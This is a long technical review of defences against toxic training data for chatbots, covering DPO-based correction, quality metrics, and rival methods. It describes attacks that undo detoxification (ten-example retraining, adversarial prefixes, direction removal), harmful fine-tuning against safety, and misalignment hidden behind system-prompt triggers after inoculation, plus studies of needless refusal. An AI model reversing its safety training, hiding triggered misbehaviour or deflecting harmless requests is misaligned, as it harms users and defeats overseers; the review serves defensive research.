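These findings give some support to the idea that DPO acts on shared features. Lee and colleagues trained on continuations of Wikipedia sentences, yet toxicity fell on very different prompts, and the model's internal state shifted in a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues used a single direction to reduce toxicity about as much as DPO did, without any training. They calculated the direction from the difference between five swear words and five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace", and adjusted the activity of 60% of the neurons by 1% to steer the models away from toxicity.

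However, a direction based on swear words is useful only against toxicity that resembles swearing. The model may represent a "yes" that endorses a slur very differently from the slur itself. Both studies scored the text with general toxicity classifiers, and neither tested replies that are toxic only in context.

There is also evidence that toxicity has several directions. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 Medium, Yang and colleagues separated toxicity into three directions and found that most neurons did not line up with them consistently. Changing one neuron could reduce one kind of toxicity and increase another. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that toxic language is too varied for a single direction, and calculates a separate one for each input from similar examples. If even openly toxic language varies this much, agreeing with a bigot and overlooking a suicide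 risk may have very little in common.

None of these models had first learned from toxic conversations that a detector missed, so the studies don't show whether DPO would correct what a model learns from such conversations.

### Whether the change can be undone

DPO could correct a wide range of missed toxicity, but further training could still easily reverse that correction. This matters to a developer who retrains a chatbot regularly, because each new batch of conversations may contain more toxic examples that the detector misses.

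Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, try to make the change more permanent. Their method, REPO, uses the same kind of pairs as DPO. It attaches a small classifier to the model's last layer, which learns to tell from the internal state at each token whether the text is the toxic or the non-toxic reply. The model trains to make this classifier fail, while keeping its predictions on non-toxic text close to the original model's. It minimises

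α × D − (1 − α) × E,

where D is the change in its predictions on non-toxic text, E is the classifier's error, and α sets the balance between them. If the model's internal states for toxic and non-toxic text become the same, its predictions for the next token must also be the same.

The researchers then tried to restore the toxicity in three ways. They retrained each model on ten toxic examples. They searched for a prompt prefix that would make the detoxified model's internal states resemble the original model's. They also calculated the average difference between the two models' internal states and removed that direction while the model was running. The table shows average Perspective toxicity scores on the 1,199 prompts that Lee and colleagues used.

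| Model and method | Original model | After detoxification | After retraining | With added text | With direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.660 | 0.315 |
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.248 |
| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.217 | 0.217 |

Ten toxic examples restored 46% of the toxicity that DPO had removed from GPT-2 Medium and 25% of what it had removed from Gemma-2B. REPO lost less of its effect, 29% in GPT-2 Medium and 15% in Gemma-2B. Its clearest advantage was against the added text, which made the DPO version of GPT-2 Medium more toxic than the original model but hardly affected the REPO version. Removing the direction worked almost equally well against both methods in GPT-2 Medium.

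DPO was much harder to reverse in Gemma-2B, so results from GPT-2 may exaggerate how fragile it is in larger models. Oddly, retraining the DPO version of Gemma-2B on harmless examples raised its score to 0.304, exactly the same as retraining it on toxic ones. Either any further training weakens the effect of DPO in this model, or the table contains a copying error.

If a chatbot behaves like these models, a developer who retrains it on new conversations should repeat the preference training each time. REPO might make the protection last longer, but Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested only base models with no instruction tuning and did not leave any kind of toxicity out of the training pairs. REPO could also cause problems with replies that are toxic only in context, because the toxic reply may differ from its correction in agreeing rather than disagreeing, and a chatbot still needs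 to represent that difference in ordinary conversation.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test this directly by hiding one class from the defence completely. For example, they could leave all replies that ignore a risk uncorrected in the fine-tuning data and keep them out of the preference pairs. They would then measure the chatbot's RTR in that class before and after DPO. If it fell about as much as in the other classes, that would strongly support the claim that DPO teaches a general preference. If it hardly changed, a developer would need at least some examples of every kind of toxicity.

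Two comparisons would help explain the result. Some toxicity might disappear simply because the chatbot had more training, so one more copy should get the same amount of DPO on pairs unrelated to toxicity. Another should go through the full defence with the hidden class's toxic examples deleted from the fine-tuning data. The difference in toxicity between this copy and the main one would show how much toxicity from the missed examples remains after DPO.

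The researchers would need to repeat the test and report the clean baseline for each class. People should also label a sample of the replies, because the evaluator may detect some classes more easily than others.

Researchers could test at the same time whether shared features explain the transfer. For each class, they would calculate the average difference between the chatbot's internal states for toxic replies and for corrected ones. If shared features are the explanation, pairs from one class should help most with classes whose differences point in a similar direction.

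Cheruvu and colleagues may be able to answer part of this question without any new training, by publishing the RTR for each class in the stress test. That would show whether the chatbots that met the overall goal were still toxic in the class that the detector mostly missed.

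## What the defence costs in conversational quality and computing time

A chatbot that changed the subject every time someone wrote to it would rarely be toxic, but it would be bad at conversation. To check whether their defence had a similar effect, Cheruvu and colleagues tested each chatbot on 1,000 harmless contexts from PersonaChat, using three automatic measures of quality. These tests cover ordinary small talk. They don't measure how well the chatbot answers hostile or distressed users, even though the defence changes those replies most.

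### Three measures

Perplexity measures how well a chatbot predicts the reply that a person actually gave. If that reply has n tokens and L is the loss used in fine-tuning,

perplexity = e^(L / n).

Suppose the human reply has three tokens, and the chatbot gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The product is 0.01, so the perplexity is (1 / 0.01)^(1/3), or about 4.6. On average, the chatbot is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Different models split text into tokens differently, so perplexity scores are only fair to compare between versions of the same chatbot.

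Fréchet BERT distance compares the chatbot's replies as a group with human replies as a group. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, feed each context and its reply into a language model together and take the list of numbers that the model produces. They calculate the average μ and the covariance Σ (a table of how the numbers vary together) for the human replies, r, and for the generated ones, g. The distance is

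‖μ_r − μ_g‖ + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. The standard Fréchet distance squares the first term. With only one number per exchange, the formula becomes the gap between the averages plus the squared gap between the standard deviations. If human exchanges average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the chatbot's average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance is 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.14. The second term penalises a chatbot whose replies are all alike.

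Cheruvu and colleagues used a version based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. When Xiang and colleagues ranked chatbots with that version on six datasets, the rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.80 and 1. On the one dataset with more detailed ratings, the correlation was 0.98 for relevance but 0.52 for content and 0.43 for grammar.

GRADE scores how well a single reply follows from its context, from 0 to 1. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE*, combine two sources of information. BERT reads the context and reply together, and a second network looks at how closely their keywords are related in ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations. Two keywords that are one link apart get a weight of 1, and two that are three links apart get a third. The researchers trained GRADE to score a real reply above a similar reply from another conversation, using the loss

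max(0, s_false − s_true + 0.1).

If the real reply scores 0.70 and the false one 0.65, the loss is 0.05. Once the real reply scores at least 0.1 higher, the loss is zero and training stops widening the gap.

How closely GRADE matches human ratings depends on the kind of conversation. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports that GRADE's scores correlate with human ratings of single replies at 0.57 on ConvAI2, which is based on PersonaChat, but at only 0.28 on everyday conversations and 0.33 on conversations about feelings. The *Optimus* experiments therefore used GRADE on the kind of conversation that suits it best, and it would be a weaker guide to the quality of a companionship chatbot's replies.

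### Results for LLaMA-2

The table shows the LLaMA-2 chatbot's scores when the refusal classifier was the detector. Lower is better for perplexity and distance, and higher is better for GRADE.

| Training | Offensive: perplexity | Offensive: distance | Offensive: GRADE | Specialised: perplexity | Specialised: distance | Specialised: GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 4.27 | 0.102 | 0.606 | 5.46 | 0.097 | 0.596 |
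| Toxic data, no defence | 5.31 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 5.83 | 0.097 | 0.601 |
| Canned correction, before DPO | 5.21 | 0.100 | 0.601 | 5.92 | 0.097 | 0.613 |
| Contextual correction, before DPO | 4.82 | 0.097 | 0.604 | 5.76 | 0.099 | 0.593 |
| Canned correction, after DPO | 5.96 | 0.105 | 0.598 | 6.27 | 0.103 | 0.606 |
| Contextual correction, after DPO | 6.22 | 0.104 | 0.624 | 6.11 | 0.102 | 0.604 |

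Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that the full defence preserves quality. The distance and GRADE results support this, but perplexity is less reassuring. In the offensive category, it rose 46%, from 4.27 on clean data to 6.22 with the full defence and contextual correction, which means that the typical probability the chatbot gave to each token of the human reply fell from 23% to 16%. In the specialised category, perplexity rose 12%.

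Most of the decline in conversational quality comes from DPO. In the offensive category, contextual correction alone lowered perplexity from 5.31 to 4.82, and DPO then raised it to 6.22. DPO trains only on flagged examples, which include small talk only when the detector raises a false alarm, and nothing in its loss function directly protects the chatbot's ability to predict small talk. The offensive category had up to about 85 DPO updates, compared with 30 in the specialised category, which may be why its perplexity rose more.

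The clean chatbot may also be too high a standard. It probably trained on 40,000 harmless examples in the offensive category, while the contaminated dataset had only 28,000 harmless examples. Comparing the defence with a chatbot trained on those 28,000 alone would show how much the defence itself lowers quality. The closest available comparison is deletion, which Cheruvu and colleagues describe as causing minimal loss of quality, though they do not report its perplexity. In their preprint, they report a GRADE score of 0.589 for deletion in the offensive category, compared with 0.624 for the full defence.

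That GRADE score of 0.624 is the highest in the table, but it is only 0.018 above the clean chatbot's. This difference is small compared with the gap of 0.1 that GRADE was trained to aim for between a real reply and a false one, and the results don't include how much the scores varied between training runs. It is safer to conclude that coherence did not fall than that the defence improved it.

None of the three measures penalised toxicity, either. In the offensive category, the undefended chatbot's replies were slightly closer to human replies than the clean chatbot's were (0.098 compared with 0.102), although it gave toxic replies to half of the toxic contexts. It behaved normally on harmless contexts.

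### Why the measures disagree

Perplexity measures how much probability the chatbot gives to the reply a person wrote in the dataset. If a user announces that they have a new puppy, the recorded reply might be, "cool, i prefer cats." A chatbot that is more likely to congratulate the user and ask the puppy's name gives that reply a low probability, so its perplexity gets worse. GRADE scores only the chatbot's own reply, which scores well because it is about the puppy.

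The opposite can also happen, as it may have with BlenderBot. The table shows BlenderBot's scores in the specialised category before any DPO, with the refusal classifier as the detector.

| Training | Perplexity | Distance | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 9.78 | 0.912 | 0.608 |
| Toxic data, no defence | 9.86 | 0.965 | 0.608 |
| Canned correction | 9.85 | 1.161 | 0.572 |
| Contextual correction | 10.52 | 1.019 | 0.604 |

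Canned correction did not worsen perplexity, and it did better on this measure than contextual correction. On the other two measures, contextual correction did better. This pattern appeared with both moderation services. One explanation is that BlenderBot had begun to use the canned sentence in harmless small talk, which would make its replies less varied and less relevant without making it worse at predicting the human replies. Cheruvu and colleagues could easily test this by searching BlenderBot's 1,000 replies for the canned sentence.

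The paper's summary overstates how much higher perplexity was with contextual correction than with canned correction. It reports averages of 14.18 for contextual correction and 12.27 for canned correction, counting only the cases in which toxicity fell below the clean baseline. This rule excludes four contextual results but only two canned ones for LLaMA-2, which has by far the lowest perplexity of the three chatbots. Across all 18 combinations of chatbot, category and detector, the averages are 12.2 for contextual correction and 11.6 for canned correction.

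### How a dull reply can score well

Replies that no person would want can also score highly on automatic measures. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, trained BlenderBot to maximise its score on each of six measures. It usually learned to give one fixed reply to everything or to copy the user's words back. On PersonaChat, one version told every user that what they had said sounded fun, then asked about their hobbies. This reply averaged 0.25 on one measure, compared with 0.15 for replies written by people.

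Deriu and colleagues report a fixed reply for each of five measures on PersonaChat, and on four of them it scored better than human replies. They did not test GRADE or Fréchet BERT distance, so these measures may be more robust. But GRADE gives higher scores to replies whose keywords are close to those in the context, and a contextual correction often begins by restating what the user said. This could explain some of its advantage on GRADE.

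In *Optimus*, the chatbot learns to give the canned reply after toxic messages, but the quality tests contain only harmless ones. LLaMA-2's scores can therefore stay good even if the canned reply is a bad answer wherever it appears. The response toxicity rate (RTR) wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it counts each canned reply as a success. A user who swears about a terrible day might read "I'm not sure what to say" as a rebuff, and someone who gets the same sentence four times in an evening will probably stop talking to the chatbot.

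People would have to judge this, but Cheruvu and colleagues report no human ratings. In a modest test, raters would see a few hundred contexts, including hostile and distressed ones, each with one reply from the defended chatbot and one from the clean chatbot in random order. They would choose the reply they would rather receive.

### Paying for lower toxicity

A developer can adjust how far DPO moves the chatbot by changing β or the number of passes through the data. Cheruvu and colleagues tried several settings in the specialised category, using contextual correction and Perspective as the detector.

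| β | Passes | RTR | Perplexity | Distance | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 10.9% | 5.86 | 0.102 | 0.610 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 8.0% | 5.95 | 0.102 | 0.618 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 7.5% | 6.05 | 0.103 | 0.620 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 11.9% | 5.85 | 0.101 | 0.624 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 15.7% | 5.71 | 0.101 | 0.611 |

Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced toxicity by almost a third and raised perplexity by 3%. Using three passes instead of one halved toxicity and raised perplexity by 6%. The two settings seem to offer the same tradeoff between toxicity and perplexity, since three passes at a β of 0.3 gave nearly the same result as two passes at 0.1. Most developers would probably accept these increases in perplexity, if perplexity is a fair measure of the loss in conversational quality.

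The exact figures are less certain than the table suggests. The appendix gives a β of 0.3 and three passes as the settings for the main experiments in this category, so the first row should match the main result for Perspective with contextual correction, which is an RTR of 7.7% and a perplexity of 6.00. The two RTRs differ by 3.2 percentage points, which is almost as large as the whole effect of changing β, and the paper doesn't explain why.

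Chance in generating the replies is unlikely to explain the whole difference, which has a standard error of about 1.3 points with 1,000 contexts in each test. The trade-off experiments may have started from a different, more toxic training run. In tests with a learning rate ten times lower, at which DPO should change very little, the RTR was between 18.9% and 21.8%, above the 16.9% that the main results give for the same chatbot before DPO. Alternatively, the main experiments may have used a lower β than the appendix gives, because the main result is close to the row for 0.1. In either case, the direction of the trade-off is credible, but a developer should measure its size on their own chatbot.

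### Computing time

Cheruvu and colleagues timed the defence in the specialised category, with 22,000 training examples, the refusal classifier and contextual correction. They used two Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics cards.

| Step | With the defence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic examples | 0.38 hours | None |
| Writing corrected replies | 1.25 hours | None |
| Training | 2.49 hours (fine-tuning and DPO) | 1.22 hours (fine-tuning only) |
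| Total | 4.12 hours | 1.22 hours |

The defence takes about 3.4 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but adds less than three hours. If renting each card cost two dollars an hour, the developer would pay about 12 dollars more. The finished chatbot needs no extra computation to answer users, because the defence runs only during training.

Detection is quick, at about 16 examples a second, because the classifier needs only the probabilities of two answers. Writing a corrected reply takes about two seconds, so the total time for this step grows with the number of flagged examples. In the offensive category, the detector would flag about 10,900 examples, and correcting them would take roughly six hours at that speed. Canned correction skips this step.

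A company that retrains its chatbot every week on users' conversations would pay these costs every week. They don't include the time a developer needs to choose the settings, read a sample of the flagged examples and test the result. On a small project, that time could easily cost more than the graphics cards.

### Needless deflection

The defence could also teach a chatbot to avoid engaging with harmless remarks that resemble toxic ones. A user who says that their football team got slaughtered, or asks what a slur in an old novel means, needs an ordinary answer. PersonaChat contains few such messages, so the quality scores are weak evidence of how the defended chatbots would handle them.

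Research on safety tuning gives some reason for concern. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 dangerous requests paired with safe answers. They varied only the wording of the safe answers. Some opened with a standard refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and others just explained what was wrong with the request. They then asked the models questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered.

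| Safe answers in the training data | Harmless questions answered (two test sets) | Dangerous requests answered (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal, then reasons | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Standard refusal only | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

Removing the standard refusal made the model much more likely to answer harmless questions, but slightly less safe. The same happened with Mistral-7B. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed refusal phrase encourages a model to react to surface cues, such as the words "blow up", rather than to what the user wants.

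The canned reply in *Optimus* is a fixed phrase of this kind, while a contextual correction can mention what was wrong with the remark. The finding suggests that canned correction would cause more needless deflection. It also favours specific contextual replies, so "It isn't fair to call people from villages dim" may be a better lesson than "I can't engage in conversations like this." But Kim and Kim tested single questions and answers, not chat, and their models had no earlier safety training.

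General measures of ability did not reveal the problem in their experiments. Llama-3.1-8B's average over six standard benchmarks stayed between 53% and 54% for the first three kinds of training in the table, although how often it answered harmless questions varied widely. The scores in *Optimus* could likewise fail to reflect needless deflection.

Results also depend on how researchers count partial refusals. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares its own safety method with ordinary safety fine-tuning on a set of difficult but harmless prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised full refusals from 26.2% to 39.9%. The new method kept them to 30.1% but partially refused another 9.7%, so the two methods' totals were almost equal. A partial refusal can still be useful. The typical one was more than 2,000 characters long, compared with 48 for a full refusal. A contextual correction that rejects a prejudice and then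 helps with the user's problem is closer to a partial refusal, and a fair test would count it separately from the canned reply.

### Longer conversations

Each quality test in *Optimus* covers one reply, so it can't show whether a chatbot repeats itself over 20 turns or recovers after misjudging a remark. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) studies such recovery in 5,970 simulated conversations, in which a user asks something that sounds harmful and then explains an innocent purpose. Of the 14 models tested, 13 eventually gave more information in these conversations than when the user stated the purpose at the start. Single-reply tests can therefore exaggerate how much less useful caution makes a chatbot, because users can often clarify their requests.

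It is unclear whether the defended chatbots would give users a contextual reply that names the problem, which would let them correct a misunderstanding. A canned reply such as "I'm not sure what to say" doesn't tell them what went wrong. If it becomes part of the context for the next turn, the chatbot may also be more likely to repeat it.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

The defence could make the chatbot worse for some users than for others. For example, the detector might mistake reclaimed words for toxicity. These are former slurs, such as "queer", that members of the insulted group now use for themselves. Suppose a user writes that they met some lovely queers at a festival, and a friend replies warmly. If the detector flags the exchange because of that word, the defence trains the chatbot to avoid the friendly reply. The chatbot could then become colder towards the people the defence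 should protect. The detector could make similar mistakes with dialects that were rare in its training data.

The *Optimus* experiments did not test for this, and their quality measures are poorly suited to finding it. Perplexity and Fréchet BERT distance compare the chatbot's language with the conversations crowdworkers wrote for PersonaChat, so a chatbot that talked well to those crowdworkers and badly to everyone else would score well on both.

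A developer can check whether the chatbot deflects some groups' harmless messages more often by writing several hundred such messages in two versions, one in standard English and one in the dialect or vocabulary of a group that will use the chatbot. Speakers of the dialect should write the second version, since imitations tend to be inaccurate. If the chatbot deflected ten of 500 messages in standard English and 30 of the same 500 in the dialect, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. The developer could run the same messages through the detector to see whether it caused the difference, and restore the original replies to any harmless training examples it had flagged.

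## Defences that change the training rule

Optimus replaces toxic replies before the chatbot trains on them. A developer can instead leave the dataset unchanged and change how the model learns from it, for instance by giving some replies less weight or by explicitly asking for toxicity during training. These methods don't need a language model to write new replies, so the chatbot can't pick up that model's faults. But most of them don't show the chatbot a good answer to a hostile or distressed message.

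### Early methods

With control tokens, the developer puts a marker for "toxic" or "non-toxic" in front of each training example. The model learns both kinds of reply and the marker for each. When the chatbot is in use, the developer always supplies the non-toxic marker. The chatbot keeps the ability to be abusive, and each mislabelled example weakens the link between marker and behaviour.

*The CRINGE Loss* (2022) trains against toxic text directly. Non-toxic replies get ordinary training. For each token of a toxic reply, the method picks another token that the model considers likely and trains the model to score it higher. If s⁺ is the alternative's score and s⁻ the toxic token's, the loss is

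−ln[e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻))].

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the alternative scores two points higher. This resembles DPO applied to single tokens, except that the preferred token comes from the model's own predictions rather than from a corrected reply.

An older method, unlikelihood training, only makes unwanted tokens less likely, so other tokens become more likely. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a person admits to stealing chewing gum, and the model trained with unlikelihood answers with a profane story about a violent father. One sample is weak evidence, but it illustrates the danger that Razin and colleagues later found in DPO, which can shift probability to a worse reply.

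### Scoring a reply as it unfolds

A single reply can contain both safe and unsafe text. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a script to attack a database, and the chatbot refuses, then offers the script, then refuses again. If a detector gives the whole reply one label, the developer must keep or discard all of it.

The paper's method, StarDSS, runs a guard model on increasingly long openings of the reply until it covers the whole text. In the main experiments, each step adds five tokens. At each step, a softmax, as in the refusal classifier, converts the guard model's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability V that the text so far is safe. In the database example, V rises during the first refusal, drops sharply when the script appears and recovers at the end.

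Training then uses V to choose between two goals. The loss for each token is

V × CE + (1 − V) × λ × KL.

CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, KL is the divergence from the original model's predictions, and λ, usually 0.5, sets the weight of KL. If V is 0.9, the loss is 0.9 × CE + 0.05 × KL, and the chatbot mostly learns to imitate the reply. If V is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × CE + 0.45 × KL, and the chatbot mostly keeps its original predictions. Unlike DPO, StarDSS has no term that makes a toxic token less likely than it was in the original model.

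The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a dataset containing only harmful answers. They then gave it two sets of dangerous requests, HEx-PHI and AdvBench, and had GPT-4o judge whether its responses were safe. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | Safe responses, HEx-PHI | Safe responses, AdvBench | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.5% | 90.2% | 47.5% |
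| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9% | 3.3% | 47.2% |
| Flagged examples deleted | 56.4% | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| StarDSS | 72.1% | 89.4% | 47.3% |

StarDSS kept the model almost as safe as it had been. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 20.41% over deletion. The average gain is 13 percentage points.

The guard model in this test missed only 3% of the harmful examples. When the researchers switched to one that missed 18%, the AdvBench result fell by 23 points with deletion and by about 4 with StarDSS. A graded score may help because an example just on the safe side of a detector's threshold still loses some influence.

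Few developers have a dataset that is entirely harmful. In a more ordinary test, the researchers mixed nine parts mathematics problems with one part harmful answers and one part trusted safety examples. On AdvBench, 94.2% of responses were safe with deletion and 97.5% with StarDSS, with almost the same accuracy in mathematics. For a dataset like this, deletion gives most of the benefit and is much simpler.

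StarDSS also comes with a mathematical guarantee:

harm after training ≤ harm of the original model + √(2 × KL) + the guard model's worst miss rate.

KL is measured here over whole replies. An intermediate step in the proof shows that the first two terms limit the harm of any fine-tuned model, whatever its training method, so the bound gives little information about StarDSS in particular. The limit is also very loose, because at a KL of 0.5 the square root is 1, which allows every reply to be harmful. A chatbot that has learned a new style of conversation could easily reach that KL.

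### StarDSS on specialised toxicity

Cheruvu and colleagues tested StarDSS on their specialised category, with the recommended segment length and λ. The RTR was 54.3%, compared with 59.6% for the undefended LLaMA-2 chatbot and a goal of 13.1%. Perplexity was about 229, compared with 5.46 on clean data, so the typical probability the chatbot gave each token of a human reply fell from 18% to 0.4%. One of the three training runs failed to converge, and the RTR is an average of the other two.

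Cheruvu and colleagues attribute the high RTR to the guard model, a Llama 3 version, scoring the toxic segments poorly. This is plausible. When a user insults people from small villages and the reply is "Ha, they really are", the reply contains no offensive word, so the guard model may give it a V close to 1. StarDSS would then train on it almost as ordinary fine-tuning would. Splitting replies into segments also helps little when the whole reply is a single short sentence, as it is here.

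A guard model that rates too much as safe cannot explain the high perplexity, though. With V close to 1 throughout, StarDSS becomes ordinary fine-tuning, which gave a perplexity of 5.83 on the same contaminated data. Cheruvu and colleagues suggest that the two parts of the loss came into conflict, but this could matter only where V was well below 1. The training settings may also have been unsuitable, or the implementation faulty. Whatever the cause, a chatbot that can hardly predict ordinary conversation is poor evidence of how toxic a working version would be.

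*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), another competing paper, reports better results with the method. In its tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems with up to 20% harmful examples. On average, the model gave harmful answers to 16.9% of malicious requests, compared with 23.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy in mathematics was also lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, at 60.0% compared with 65.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, with 10% harmful examples, the method cut harmful answers from 27.3% to 10.0% and slightly improved accuracy.

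Researchers usually know their own method best and have less reason to find good settings for a rival's. The recommended λ came from experiments with a one-billion-weight model and mathematics problems, so it may not suit a larger chatbot trained on small talk. In the *Shape it Up!* experiments, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 lowered safety on AdvBench from 95% to 82%.

The two methods also differed in both detector and training rule. Optimus met its goal in this category even with OpenAI's moderation service, which misses most replies that ignore a risk. This counts in Optimus's favour, because it shows that a poor detector does not have to ruin a defence. But researchers would need to give both methods the same detector to find out which training rule is better. The refusal classifier, for example, could score unfinished replies for StarDSS. Before making this comparison, they should reproduce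 one of the published StarDSS results. They should also tune the learning rate and λ for the new data, and include the offensive category, where a guard model should do better.

For now, the test is a good reason not to use StarDSS with its default settings against toxicity that depends on context, but it doesn't show that the idea fails. Even a well-tuned version might do no better than the clean baseline, because it keeps the chatbot close to the original model's behaviour on unsafe segments and never supplies a better reply.

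### Supplying the toxicity from outside

If something outside a model's weights already makes toxic replies likely during training, those replies change the weights less. The developer can remove this outside influence after training.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a model's internal state. They prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to avoid it. The difference between its average internal states in the two cases is a direction, v, which they call a persona vector. They also make vectors for sycophancy (flattering agreement) and for making up facts.

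A persona vector can screen conversations before training. The researchers compare the model's internal state for the recorded reply, a, with its state for the reply it would have written itself, b:

score = (a − b) · v / ‖v‖.

A dataset with a high average score is likely to strengthen the trait. The score predicts an example's effect on one particular model, whereas an ordinary detector gives the same result for every model. In tests on real users' conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the score identified some harmful training examples that a filter based on another language model had missed.

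The second use is during training, when the researchers add a multiple of v to the model's internal state to push it towards the unwanted trait. They stop adding it when training ends. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this limited how much of the trait the models acquired and damaged their general ability less than steering a finished model away from the trait.

The developer has to name the trait first, which is a problem when the dataset may contain any kind of toxicity. A vector for malice might not help with a chatbot that cheerfully agrees with bigots. A vector for sycophancy might, but it could miss replies in which the chatbot overlooks a suicide risk. A developer could screen with several vectors, but would still have to think of the right traits.

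*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) uses words instead of vectors, changing the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour. To stop a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, for example, the prompts request code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. A developer with toxic conversations could add "Give a rude and insulting reply" to the contexts during training and leave it out afterwards.

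This could work because the instruction lowers the loss on toxic replies, so making the model ruder in general would reduce that loss much less. For example, a toxic reply with a probability of one in 1,000 in its normal context has a loss of −ln 0.001, or 6.9. If the instruction raises the probability to one in five, the loss is only 1.6.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings. One used toxic replies from Reddit, which makes the study unusually relevant to chatbots. Across the four settings, the method reduced learning of the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing learning of the intended skills.

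They also found that a prompt worked better if it drew out the behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning, so a developer can compare prompts without training a model for each one. A safety-aligned model such as LLaMA-2-Chat, however, might refuse to be insulting and so get little protection from the prompt.

The chatbot may also learn to ignore an instruction to be rude if only 10% of the replies are toxic, because the other 90% contradict it. The developer could add the instruction only to examples flagged as toxic, but would then need a detector. The method would also closely resemble control tokens, with a sentence in place of the marker.

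There is also evidence that inoculation can hide a trait without removing it. Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), studied models that became broadly malicious when trained on insecure code. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" (an instruction placed before the conversation) reduced this effect in standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained this way still behaved badly under some other system prompts, including benign ones.

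The result resembles a backdoor with a trigger that nobody chose. Many companies give their chatbots a long system prompt that sets a name, a tone and a list of rules. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the chatbot both with the system prompt it will use in deployment and with no system prompt.

### Hardening the model and weighting the examples

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can harden a model before a customer's data arrives, using extra safety training intended to make later harmful examples less effective. During fine-tuning, they can also use weighting to reduce the influence of suspicious examples. Most studies of these defences measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their results may not carry over to abusive or careless conversation.

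Vaccine and Booster are two older hardening methods. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal states while the model learns to refuse dangerous requests. It picks the disturbance that most disrupts the refusals, so that the model learns to refuse despite it. Booster takes a trial step of harmful training, measures how much progress that step makes, and adjusts the weights so that such steps make less progress.

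Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combine them in VaccineBooster. Each update follows the gradient

g = g_safe + λ × (g_harm − g′_harm),

where g_safe comes from learning to refuse under Vaccine's disturbance, g_harm is the gradient of harmful training at the current weights, and g′_harm is the same gradient after the trial step. In an attack on Llama-2-7B, the combination had the lowest score for harmful content from OpenAI's moderation service, 0.315. Booster alone preserved the most refusals, at 50%. The test used ten prompts and one run per method, so 50% means five refusals, and the true rate could be anywhere between about 19% and 81%. Akram and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little to establish a difference between the methods.

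Antibody combines hardening with weighting. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, first train the model so that small changes to its weights barely improve its ability to produce harmful answers. During fine-tuning, they then compare the probability of each recorded reply y with that of a standard refusal to the same context X:

r = ln[p(y | X) / p(refusal | X)].

A low r means that the model is more likely to refuse, which suggests that the example is harmful. The softmax function converts the r values in each training batch into weights. In a batch of two examples with r values of 2 and −1, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.05 at a softmax temperature of 1.

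Antibody reduced the share of harmful answers from 33.6% to 7.0%, averaged over four tasks with 20% harmful data. Its worst result was on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions and the closest of the four tasks to open conversation. Antibody left 24.2% of answers harmful on that task, while Lisa, an older method, left 11.4%.

Giving less weight to examples where the model is likely to refuse could misjudge ordinary chat. A model is unlikely to answer a complaint about a slow colleague with "I cannot fulfill your request", even if the complaint includes a prejudiced remark, so a reply that agrees with the prejudice could keep a high weight. A decent answer to a very abusive message could lose its weight because a refusal is likely there, and the chatbot would learn less from the examples it most needs.

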